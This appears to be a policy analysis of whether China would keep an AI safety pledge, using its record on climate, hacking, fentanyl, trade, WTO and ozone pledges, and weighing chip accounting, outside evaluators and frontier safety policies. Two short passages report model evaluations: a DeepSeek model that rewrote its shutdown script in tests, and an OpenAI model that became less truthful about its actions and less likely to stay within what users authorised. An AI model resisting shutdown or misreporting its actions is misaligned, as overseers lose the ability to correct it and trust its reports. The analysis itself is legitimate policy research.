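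The critics therefore have the better argument about a slowdown in AI. Beijing would find it hard to limit the training of its best models, and its record on hard climate pledges is poor. The defenders have a good point about smaller agreements. If China promised to share reports of AI accidents, its climate record would be a reason to expect it to keep that promise, because doing so would require little sacrifice and officials would probably have checked beforehand that they could comply.

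### What an AI pledge would need

The climate record would support a Chinese pledge to restrain AI only if most of the following were true:

- **Chinese companies would gain from it, or at least not lose much to foreign rivals.** A safety standard that helped them sell models abroad would pass this test. A ceiling on training would pass only if American companies faced one too.
- **Beijing could not redefine the target alone.** A limit on computing power would need an agreed way of counting it, and enough published data for outsiders to check the total. Researchers caught the change in carbon intensity because China publishes its fuel use, but it publishes nothing comparable about training runs.
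- **The pledge would cover models that companies keep for themselves.** These are the AI equivalent of captive coal plants. China's rules on generative AI already exempt models that companies do not offer to the public, so a pledge that followed those rules would have the same kind of loophole.
- **One agency would be responsible, and officials' careers would depend on the result.** The overseas coal pledge had neither, while the energy target for 2010 shows how hard local officials will work when they have a number to reach.
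- **The leadership would stick to it after a security scare.** An American model that could break into Chinese power grids might do to an AI pledge what the shortages of 2021 did to the promises on coal.
- **A small breach would do little harm.** Cutting carbon intensity by 12% when the target was 18% still helps the climate. With AI, a single training run above the limit could produce the model that the limit was meant to prevent.

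## China's record on trade, drugs, cyber theft and ozone pledges

China has kept its climate pledges mainly where they suited its own industries. Nobody could do much to punish a breach, so the pledges provide little evidence about whether outside detection or pressure improves compliance. Five promises in other fields provide better evidence because they differ in who could detect a breach, who had to comply and what the United States did in return.

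| Promise | Cost to China | Who could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to hack for trade secrets (2015) | Free technology for its companies | Security firms and US agencies, with difficulty | Intrusions were already falling; the US later accused China of stealing again |
| To control all fentanyl-type drugs (2019) | Very little legal trade | US customs and drug laboratories | Direct shipments almost stopped, and Chinese ingredients took their place |
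| To buy $200 billion more from America (2020) | Business moved from other suppliers | Anyone with trade statistics | China bought none of the extra |
| To obey World Trade Organization rulings (since 2001) | Some subsidies, duties and import barriers | Trading partners, more easily for laws than for practice | China nearly always changed the rule; practice is less clear |
| To stop making the gas CFC-11 (by 2010) | Slightly dearer foam | Air-monitoring stations | Factories broke the ban, then emissions fell after a crackdown |

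### Hacking for trade secrets

On 25 September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for economic advantage. Both could still hack for political and military intelligence. Keeping the promise would have meant a real loss for China, since stolen designs can save a company years of research. But Obama had said a week earlier that he was preparing measures that would strain relations, and the agreement helped Xi avoid them.

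Most of the evidence on what followed comes from FireEye, an American security company. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and 262 intrusions, 182 of them in the United States. The number of intrusions under way fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

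This decline began more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. FireEye credits Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, his campaign against officers who used state resources for private ends, the 2013 publicity about Chinese hacking, and the American indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014. Intrusions dropped further just before Xi's visit to Washington, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment. FireEye's Kevin Mandia said in NDTV's *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US* that the threat of sanctions also helped.

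FireEye's figures are limited because the company sees mainly its own customers' networks. A sceptic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* called the sample small. Attacks could also have appeared to decline because hackers had learned to hide better. After the agreement, 13 groups still broke into companies in America, Europe and Japan. Some of them looked for navigation software, which has both military and commercial uses, so even a detected theft might not have broken the promise.

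American officials later concluded that the theft had continued or resumed. In 2018 the US Trade Representative found that China engaged in cyber-enabled theft of trade secrets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). That finding is weak evidence of a breach because the investigation also covered years before the pledge. An indictment that December is stronger evidence. The Justice Department charged two men with a hacking campaign against technology companies that lasted into 2018, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security.

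The officers indicted in 2014 had belonged to the army, so Xi may have curbed undisciplined military hackers, as he wanted to anyway, and left commercial theft to a more careful agency. Freelance hackers could explain some of the later intrusions, but they can't explain a campaign run with a ministry. By 2018 the United States was also imposing tariffs on China, so Beijing had less goodwill left to protect. Outsiders cannot tell whether Xi never meant the promise or later decided it wasn't worth keeping.

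### Fentanyl and its ingredients

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that caused most American overdose deaths at the peak of the crisis. Before 2019, Chinese traffickers sent it to the United States by international mail and courier (Congressional Research Service, 2023). China banned variants one at a time, so traffickers could evade the bans by altering the molecule slightly. After Xi met Trump in December 2018, China announced that it would control the whole class of drugs, including variants nobody had made yet. It did so in May 2019, partly "to respond to the U.S. side's concern", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2021). China gave up little, since most of these variants have no known legitimate use.

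Judged on its own terms, China's fentanyl ban is the clearest success among the five cases. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) reports that 97% of the high-purity fentanyl seized from shipments to the United States in 2016 and 2017 came from China. In March 2025 the State Department said officials had detected almost none arriving directly from China since the ban.

Mexican cartels now make the drug instead, largely from precursors (the chemicals used to synthesise it) that Chinese companies sell. China's promise had covered finished drugs, and traffickers adapted to it, so the shift could have happened without bad faith on China's part. China also has real difficulty controlling local sellers, because its chemical industry is enormous and a seller can switch to an ingredient that is not yet on any list. But the State Department complained that in many instances China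 had not acted against sellers of unlisted precursors, and called its enforcement "uneven and opaque".

China's efforts to control drug precursors have closely followed its relations with Washington. Beijing suspended cooperation on drugs in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and stepped up its efforts again after Xi met President Biden in November 2023. Yates (2026) told Congress that in mid-2025 Beijing finished listing the fentanyl precursors under international control, which brought it into line with a 1988 UN convention. China began requiring export permits for 13 precursors in November 2025, after a Trump–Xi summit, and added more around the leaders' meetings in May and September 2026. By then exporters to North America needed permits for 18 chemicals, according to Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals* (2026).

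Chinese and American police also work together on cases. Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese police arrested 21 people in August in a joint investigation with the FBI into ingredients for synthetic cannabis. The same month, a Chinese court convicted two men of trafficking precursors, three years after American drug agents supplied information on the case.

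These controls may have saved many lives. American deaths from synthetic opioids fell from 77,695 in the year to June 2023 to about 37,393 in 2025. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, a paper in *Science* by Peter Reuter, Kasey Vangelov and others, infers from American and Canadian government data and Reddit discussions that fentanyl became scarcer from mid-2023. The researchers think Chinese restrictions on precursors were the likely cause. Deaths also fell in Canada under very different drug policies, which makes a shared shortage more plausible.

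Overdose deaths started to fall some months before the November 2023 summit, so the cooperation that followed it cannot have begun the decline. Liu (2026) told Congress that wider access to the antidote naloxone, better treatment and changes within the cartels may also have contributed to it. NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026) found that the total volume of precursor shipments to Mexico had stayed broadly stable since 2020, while routes and sellers changed.

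### The Phase One purchases

In January 2020 China and the United States signed the Phase One trade deal, which paused their tariff war. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels, or $502.4 billion in all. In *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, the economist Chad Bown (2022) used trade data to show that China bought $288.8 billion. That was 57% of the target and $13.6 billion less than it would have bought at 2017 levels.

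| Exports | Share of target reached | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Farm goods | 83% | Soybean sales recovered but still fell over 30% short |
| Manufactured goods | 59% | Carmakers had moved production abroad; crashes grounded Boeing's 737 MAX |
| Services | 52% | The pandemic cut travel by 90% |
| Energy | 37% | The US industry had warned that it lacked the capacity |

The pandemic explains the collapse in tourism, but it explains less of the other shortfalls. China's total goods imports held steady in 2020 and grew by 31% in 2021, so Chinese customers were still buying from other countries. Beijing also could not order all the purchases. It controls state grain traders and oil companies, but it could not make families send their children to American universities. Bown thinks the target was unrealistic from the start and that both sides showed some bad faith in signing it. Washington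 also kept most of its tariffs, which raised American exporters' costs.

Some of Beijing's choices widened the shortfall. The Congressional Research Service lists China's efforts to find other suppliers of food and energy among the causes, and the Biden administration complained that Chinese policy was holding back aircraft orders.

By June 2020, China had reached only 54% of the pro-rated target. The shortfall was public, but it had few consequences. The USTR (2025) opened a formal investigation into China's compliance in October 2025, almost four years after the deadline.

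A newer promise is following a similar course. In May 2026 the White House announced that China would buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year through 2028. By September China had fallen behind on everything but soybeans, according to Farm Policy News' *China Hasn’t Met Pledge to Increase US Ag Purchases, Except for Soybeans* (2026). In November Beijing said further purchases depended on tariff cuts agreed in September, according to Good's *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful* (2026). A few state companies can buy soybeans in bulk, so this was also the easiest part of the promise for Beijing to carry out by order.

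### World Trade Organization rulings

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, which let other members challenge its trade policies before international panels. A member that wins a case can check whether China has complied and, if it has not, seek permission to retaliate with tariffs.

Zhou, in *The Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*, counts 27 completed cases against China by October 2021. China settled 15 and lost 12. Zhou finds only one major failure to comply, over the right to import films, for which China compensated by giving American films more access to its market. Zhou considers this record better than those of the other main users of the system. Bacchus, Lester and Zhu (2018), in a paper for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, agree that China does "a reasonably good job" of complying.

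Such counts mostly measure formal compliance: whether China repealed or rewrote the measure that a panel ruled against. Substantive compliance would mean that foreign companies then received the treatment they had been promised. In *Paper Compliance* (2013), the law scholar Timothy Webster argues that China has a strong record of formal compliance, but that new legislation does not guarantee substantive compliance.

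The United States won a case against China over electronic card payments in 2012, and Zhou lists it as implemented because China revised its regulations. Yet a Chinese state monopoly still controlled the market when the two countries signed Phase One more than seven years later. In that deal, American negotiators obtained only a promise that China would review applications from Visa, Mastercard and American Express.

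Zhou describes several ways a country can comply with a WTO ruling and lose little. China took about three and a half years to remove illegal charges on imported car parts, and by then its car industry was the second largest in the world. It dropped export limits on rare earths after losing a case, but a year later the United States and the European Union were challenging similar limits on other raw materials. The WTO does not make a losing country pay for past harm, so delay carries no penalty. As Zhou stresses, America and Europe exploit the same gaps, so China's use of them is poor evidence of unusual bad faith.

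China's record is good largely because complying benefited it domestically. Many of the measures it removed, including tax rebates for chipmakers and subsidies for wind turbines, no longer mattered much to its industrial plans. Central control also helped, because ministries can rewrite a regulation without persuading thousands of businesses. But the same control lets Beijing act without a published rule that other countries could challenge. In 2020 officials reportedly told state importers informally to stop buying Australian coal, and Australia had no published measure to take to a panel.

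### The banned gas CFC-11

CFC-11 destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. Manufacturers widely used it to make insulating foam until the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, banned its production worldwide from 2010. Substitutes existed, so the ban cost China little, but a small foam factory could save money by using CFC-11.

CFC-11 emissions began to rise in 2013, when they should have kept falling, and scientists reported the rise in 2018. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) uses frequent air measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the air has often passed over eastern China. By modelling the winds, researchers could use the amount of gas in the air to estimate how much the region had emitted.

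According to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*, the studies and other investigations led China to crack down. Science News reports that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes less than its yearly average for 2014 to 2017. NOAA (2021), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, attributes 60% of the global decline to the region, give or take 30 percentage points. Emissions of related chemicals also fell, which suggests that factories had stopped making the gas.

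Weak control over local factories explains the original breach better than bad faith does, because the central government gained almost nothing from illegal foam. Enforcement is the most likely cause of the recovery, although the evidence is mainly timing. Relations with Washington do not explain the recovery, since they were getting worse in 2018 and 2019, and the pandemic came later.

NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)* notes that the rest of the global fall in CFC-11 emissions probably came from places the monitoring stations do not cover. If the illegal factories had been in one of those places, scientists would have known that somebody was cheating but not who.

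### What went with compliance

| Case | Outside detection | Central control over those who must comply | Benefit to China from complying | Link to American conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Partial | Uneven, then stronger | Low once the threat of sanctions faded | Strong in 2015 |
| Finished fentanyl drugs | Good | Fair | Moderate: better relations at little cost | Strong |
| Phase One | Almost complete | Strong over state buyers only | Low | Strong |
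| WTO rulings | Good for laws, poor for practice | Strong over laws | Often high | Retaliation possible |
| CFC-11 | Good, after a delay of years | Weak, then stronger | Moderate: reputation at little cost | Little |

Outside detection alone did not make China keep its promises. The Phase One trade deal was the easiest to check, and China still missed its target by more than $200 billion. But detection mattered a great deal where Beijing had no strong reason to tolerate the breach. China would probably have done much less about CFC-11 if foreign stations had not found the gas.

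The results best fit the explanation that China is more likely to keep pledges that require little sacrifice and bring benefits at home. It complied most fully when it had little to lose, as with fentanyl variants and old subsidies, and least when it had to give up stolen technology or favour American suppliers over others. Its climate record fits the same pattern.

Central control helps China keep its promises only when Beijing wants to keep them. It made WTO rulings easy to implement on paper, but where it was lacking, foam factories ignored a ban on ozone-depleting chemicals for years. Central control also gives Beijing more ways to evade a promise quietly.

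The prospect of American sanctions or tariffs helped produce China's promises on hacking and fentanyl. But linking promises to American conduct also gave Beijing leverage. Once drug cooperation was part of the wider relationship, Beijing could withdraw it over Taiwan, and it has since made further farm purchases depend on the tariff cuts in a reciprocal trade agreement.

Five cases cannot establish a rule. Even if each of the four factors were either present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and at most five of them appear here. The cases are also well known because somebody could measure the result, so promises that China broke without anyone noticing are missing. Knowing that China broke a promise also makes it easier to call that promise burdensome. A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. Phase One shows that China does not always comply when others are watching,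 and CFC-11 shows that it can correct a breach without pressure from Washington.

### Applying the record to AI

Beijing would have little trouble enforcing an AI pledge on the Chinese companies that can train leading models. There are few of them, and they depend on large data centres and on official approval for their public services, which makes them much easier to supervise than foam workshops or chemical exporters. A large breach would therefore probably mean that Beijing had ordered or tolerated it. Foreigners who discovered one could draw a firmer conclusion about the government's intentions than they could from the CFC-11 case.

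A broken AI safety pledge would be harder to discover than the CFC-11 emissions were. The wind carried CFC-11 to South Korea, but a training run emits nothing that identifies what a company is training or how capable the result is. Foreigners can test only the models that a company releases. Some physical traces, such as chips and data centres, are easier to observe from abroad.

Delay also weakens the incentive to keep a promise. Five years passed between the first rise in CFC-11 and its public discovery, and WTO cases commonly take three years or more, while a company can train a model in months. In the earlier example of repeated cooperation, partners whose help was worth 3 a year to China withdrew it the year after a breach, so China lost 27 in all. If they needed five years to find out, China would lose only about 18 (3 × 0.9⁵ ÷ 0.1). A gain of 20 would then be enough for China to break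 a promise that it would have kept under quick detection.

The fentanyl case shows why the scope of an AI pledge matters. If China and the United States limited the size of a single training run, developers could get around the limit, for example by training on the outputs of stronger models or giving a smaller model more computing power when it answers. A limit on dangerous abilities would be harder to sidestep, but abilities are what outsiders find hardest to observe in an unreleased model.

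Prospects therefore vary with the pledge. The ratings below are rough judgments from the five cases.

| Possible pledge | Outside detection | Benefit to China | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn other countries of AI accidents that could cross borders | Partial: victims abroad would notice some | High, if others do the same | Fairly good |
| Remove weapons knowledge from models before releasing their weights | Good: foreigners can test the models | Moderate | Fair |
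| Limit the training of the strongest models | Poor without special arrangements | Negative unless America also stops | Poor without them |

A limit on training would have to be tied to American conduct, but none of the five cases is a good test of such an exchange. The hacking agreement bound both governments on paper, but Washington said it already did not steal trade secrets for its companies, so Beijing had no change in American behavior to look for. A training limit would require both governments to give up something they want, and either might suspend it over an unrelated dispute, as Beijing did with drug cooperation in 2022.

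## Actions that would show restraint and could be checked from abroad

A Chinese measure can persuade sceptical foreigners only if they can see whether China carries it out, and if it requires a greater sacrifice than a China racing to lead in AI would make just to be believed. The table lists seven candidates, several of which CSET suggested in general terms, with rough judgments of how much China would give up by adopting each one without other countries doing the same.

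| Measure | Type of cost | Price for a restrained China | Price for a racing China | What foreigners could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law that stops training at a set level of dangerous ability | Tying hands | Moderate: some delay | High: it must stop or break its own law | The law and any penalties, but not secret training |
| A duty to publish tests of dangerous abilities before launch | Tying hands | Low: staff and some embarrassment | Low to moderate: rivals learn about its models | The results, which they can check on open models |
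| Large state testing centres | Sunk | Moderate: money and scarce chips | Low to moderate: the tests also help improve models | Budgets, buildings and published work |
| Withholding a finished model | Sunk | Moderate: lost sales | Moderate, or high if its laboratories must also stop using the model | That the model is not on sale |
| Regular accounts of AI chips in data centres | Installment | Moderate: exposes its computing capacity | High: secret training becomes harder | Declared chips and, with inspections, some hidden ones |
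| Outside evaluators inside laboratories | Installment | Moderate to high: risk of leaks | High: they could witness a breach | Whatever the evaluators may report |
| A deposit that China loses if it breaks a limit | Reducible | Low: it gets the money back | High, if others are likely to detect a breach | The deposit, but not the breach |

### Laws and published tests

A law would be most informative if it named specific abilities, such as carrying out a major cyberattack without human help, and halted training until inspectors had approved the safeguards. Beijing could ignore such a law, but its regulators and developers would know it was doing so, and foreigners who found out could cite the clause. China has promised AI legislation and safety standards without saying whether they will include such a limit. Reports of the planning agency's November announcement gave no timetable, according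 to AiSeek's news digest *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026).

Publishing test results is much easier, yet Chinese companies seldom do it. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could find published safety results for only 31, and only nine had results by the time of launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may have tested other models privately, and the count includes models from years when such tests were rare everywhere. A Chinese rule requiring publication would demand little sacrifice, so it would be fairly weak evidence of restraint, but Beijing also has no good excuse for not having one.

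### Testing centres and withheld models

State-backed Chinese institutes already test models for dangerous abilities, though the government has not published its total spending on this testing. More spending alone would not show restraint, because engineers can also use the tests to find a model's weaknesses. A centre with the power to block a model's launch would be better evidence. Other countries have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 of them and found that most were better prepared institutionally than in technical evaluation or verifying compliance.

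In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that in internal tests the model had become worse at describing its own actions truthfully and at staying within what users had authorised. No Chinese company is known to have given up a finished flagship model for safety, but Z.ai delayed releasing its weights by two weeks, and Moonshot left hacking data out of a model's training.

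A company can also keep using a model that it withholds from the public. An Anthropic spokesperson said in November that keeping a model inside the company does not ensure that it is safe, according to China National Radio's website. If China were racing to build more advanced AI, it would willingly withhold its best model from foreigners while its own laboratories used it to build the next one. Withholding a model is therefore convincing evidence of restraint only if outsiders can learn what the laboratory does with it.

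### Chip accounts and outside evaluators

Patell and Guest explain that to check a promise about AI, outsiders have to confirm that the systems they know about comply and that no powerful systems are hidden. Accounting for chips would help find hidden systems, because training a leading model takes a great many chips.

Any account of China's chips would have to be accurate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a forbidden training run needs 50,000 chips and China has 2 million. Missing 5% of them would leave 100,000 chips unaccounted for, enough for two secret runs. A single declaration would therefore probably not be enough, and inspectors would have to keep comparing chip deliveries and electricity use with what they found in the data centres.

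If China were racing, it could still easily afford to keep accounts, so the expense would be little evidence of restraint. Losing the chance to train in secret would hurt it much more. China is not known to have offered foreigners any such accounts.

Outside evaluators would examine the known systems. DeepSeek has taken a step towards this by commissioning Concordia AI to assess its model V4-Pro-0813, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. Concordia published the assessment on 25 November. Some of the results were unflattering, which makes the assessment more credible than a company's own praise of its model. Without the company's filters, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time, compared with 12% with the filters on, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

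But Concordia is a Chinese organisation, and it assessed a finished model. An evaluator working inside the laboratory could also observe the model's training and internal use. One visit would not be enough, because anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

### A deposit

Patell and Guest also discuss escrow, in which a state hands over assets that it gets back only if it keeps its promise. Let D be the deposit, q the chance that others detect a breach, and g the gain from breaking the promise. The state does better by keeping its word as long as:

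q × D ≥ g

If cheating is worth 15 and others would catch it half the time, the deposit has to be at least 30. If they would catch it only one time in ten, it has to be 150. A deposit therefore can't replace chip accounts or evaluators, although it can make up for some of their weaknesses.

Escrow is far from normal diplomatic practice, and China is not known to have proposed it. Beijing would also worry about who held the money, because Western governments froze Russia's reserves in 2022. CSET's example of a reducible cost, investment in interpretable AI models, would be easier to arrange. But China would want such models even if it were racing to develop AI, because engineers can fix a model more easily when they understand how it works.

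### Requiring frontier safety policies

Zhang and colleagues propose that, as a more immediate step, Chinese regulators require frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, says how it will test for them, and commits to precautions it will take if a model crosses a threshold. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon until the company has added safeguards that outside testers cannot defeat. People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025.

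The proposal fits the emergency system China already uses for floods and epidemics. Choosing thresholds and precautions belongs to the prevention phase, and regular model testing to the monitoring phase. Zhang and colleagues compare this testing to how China's earthquake agency monitors seismic activity. The response and recovery phases would need other measures, such as cutting off access to a dangerous model, including for the company's own staff, and investigating afterwards without blaming individuals.

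The policies would also fill a gap in the rules for launching a chatbot. At present a company must keep records of its training data and its monitoring plans, and its model must pass tests for the 31 risks in the national standard. Zhang and colleagues would also require a frontier safety policy in the records and add tests for catastrophic risk, possibly the ones the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed. The policy would have to include several thresholds above the current model's abilities, so regulators would know what the company planned to do about models it had not yet built. In a February 2024 version of its requirements, TC260 already told companies to pay attention to AI that could copy itself, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons.

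The requirement's value as evidence of restraint would depend on who chose the thresholds. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether companies would set their own or the state would demand particular precautions at fixed levels. If China were racing, it could accept the first version by approving thresholds that no model would reach for years. The second would be much harder to accept, especially if one of the precautions was to stop training.

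If regulators enforced the policies only through the existing approval process, models kept for internal use would still be exempt. Zhang and colleagues suggest legislation as another route, and a law could cover developers whether or not they launch anything. They concede that the policies work only for dangers that people can anticipate and measure, and that companies checking themselves may underreport problems. Foreigners would gain little unless China made companies publish their policies, as California has done since January 2026.

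### DeepSeek's own thresholds

DeepSeek published a summary of something similar on 3 December 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area the company compares a new model with existing ones:

| Level | Abilities in the area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary safety assessment |
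| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Further risk analysis, precautions and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The same approval, and proof of an adequate safety margin |

Before it releases any model openly, DeepSeek tests it without the filters that protect its online service, since people who download the weights don't get those filters. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, from teams including management, safety and product, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Outside experts can join if needed, so the people who decide on a release mostly work for the company that would profit from it.

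The levels also shift as rivals release stronger open models. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on a hacking test and DeepSeek's new model scores 58, which makes it L1. If a rival then releases an open model that scores 75, DeepSeek's next model can score 74 and still be L1. DeepSeek can defend this, because a slightly weaker model adds little danger when a stronger one is already public. But if every company reasoned this way, each release would make the next one easier to justify. The fixed thresholds that Zhang and colleagues describe would not rise when a rival releases a stronger model.

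Foreigners could test whether a released model matched DeepSeek's description of it. They could not check the safety margin for an L3 model, since the company has not committed to publishing its full analysis. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the news site Guancha (观察者网), reported that the policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website a day after its publication, and gave no explanation. Users had saved copies, so critics can still quote the policy if DeepSeek departs from it, but a policy the company can take down overnight does not bind it very tightly.

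### What openness would expose

Measures that let foreigners check China's promises would also reveal information that China has reason to hide. Washington would learn from chip accounts how well its export controls were working and where to tighten them. Evaluators who watched training could learn methods that give a company its advantage, and criminals could learn from detailed hacking results which open model to download. In July 2026 Beijing was considering a national security law against AI theft (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*). A government that worries about theft would hesitate to let foreigners into its laboratories even if it meant to keep its promises.

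In the earlier example of a halt to training, either kind of state gained 10 by being believed, but a restrained state lost 4 by halting and a racing state lost 15. If inspections also exposed secrets worth 7, the restrained state would lose 11 in all, more than the 10 it would gain, and would turn the inspectors away as the racing state would.

Refusing inspectors is weaker evidence of bad faith than accepting them is of good faith. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that China is restrained, and that 40% of restrained states and 5% of racing ones would accept inspectors. Acceptance would raise the observer's estimate to about 77%, while refusal would lower it only to about 21%, because most restrained states would also refuse.

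Acceptance or refusal would be more informative if the inspections were less intrusive. If 80% of restrained states would accept them and still only 5% of racing ones, acceptance would raise the belief to about 87% and refusal would lower it to about 8%. Inspectors could count chips without seeing what they compute, or run agreed tests and report only whether a model passed. Such limits also leave more room for cheating, so more racing states might accept. Patell and Guest discuss chips with built-in mechanisms to enforce limits on AI systems, but cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. A foreign government that wants to learn about Beijing's intentions should offer the least intrusive inspection that would still catch a serious breach, because it would learn very little from a refusal of full access.

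### An American promise under the same tests

The same tests apply to American statements. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023 and committed to pausing development if its safety measures were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, citing collective action problems, in which a company that stops alone may fall behind. The promise had required little of the company while no pause was needed, and could be withdrawn without anyone else's permission. A Chinese observer who had treated it as proof of American restraint would have been wrong.

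Anthropic's later conduct is better evidence. 刘 reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. A company in a race would not want to lose two months. But Beijing cannot see whether the training has really stopped, and Anthropic's decision does not bind its American competitors or the US government.
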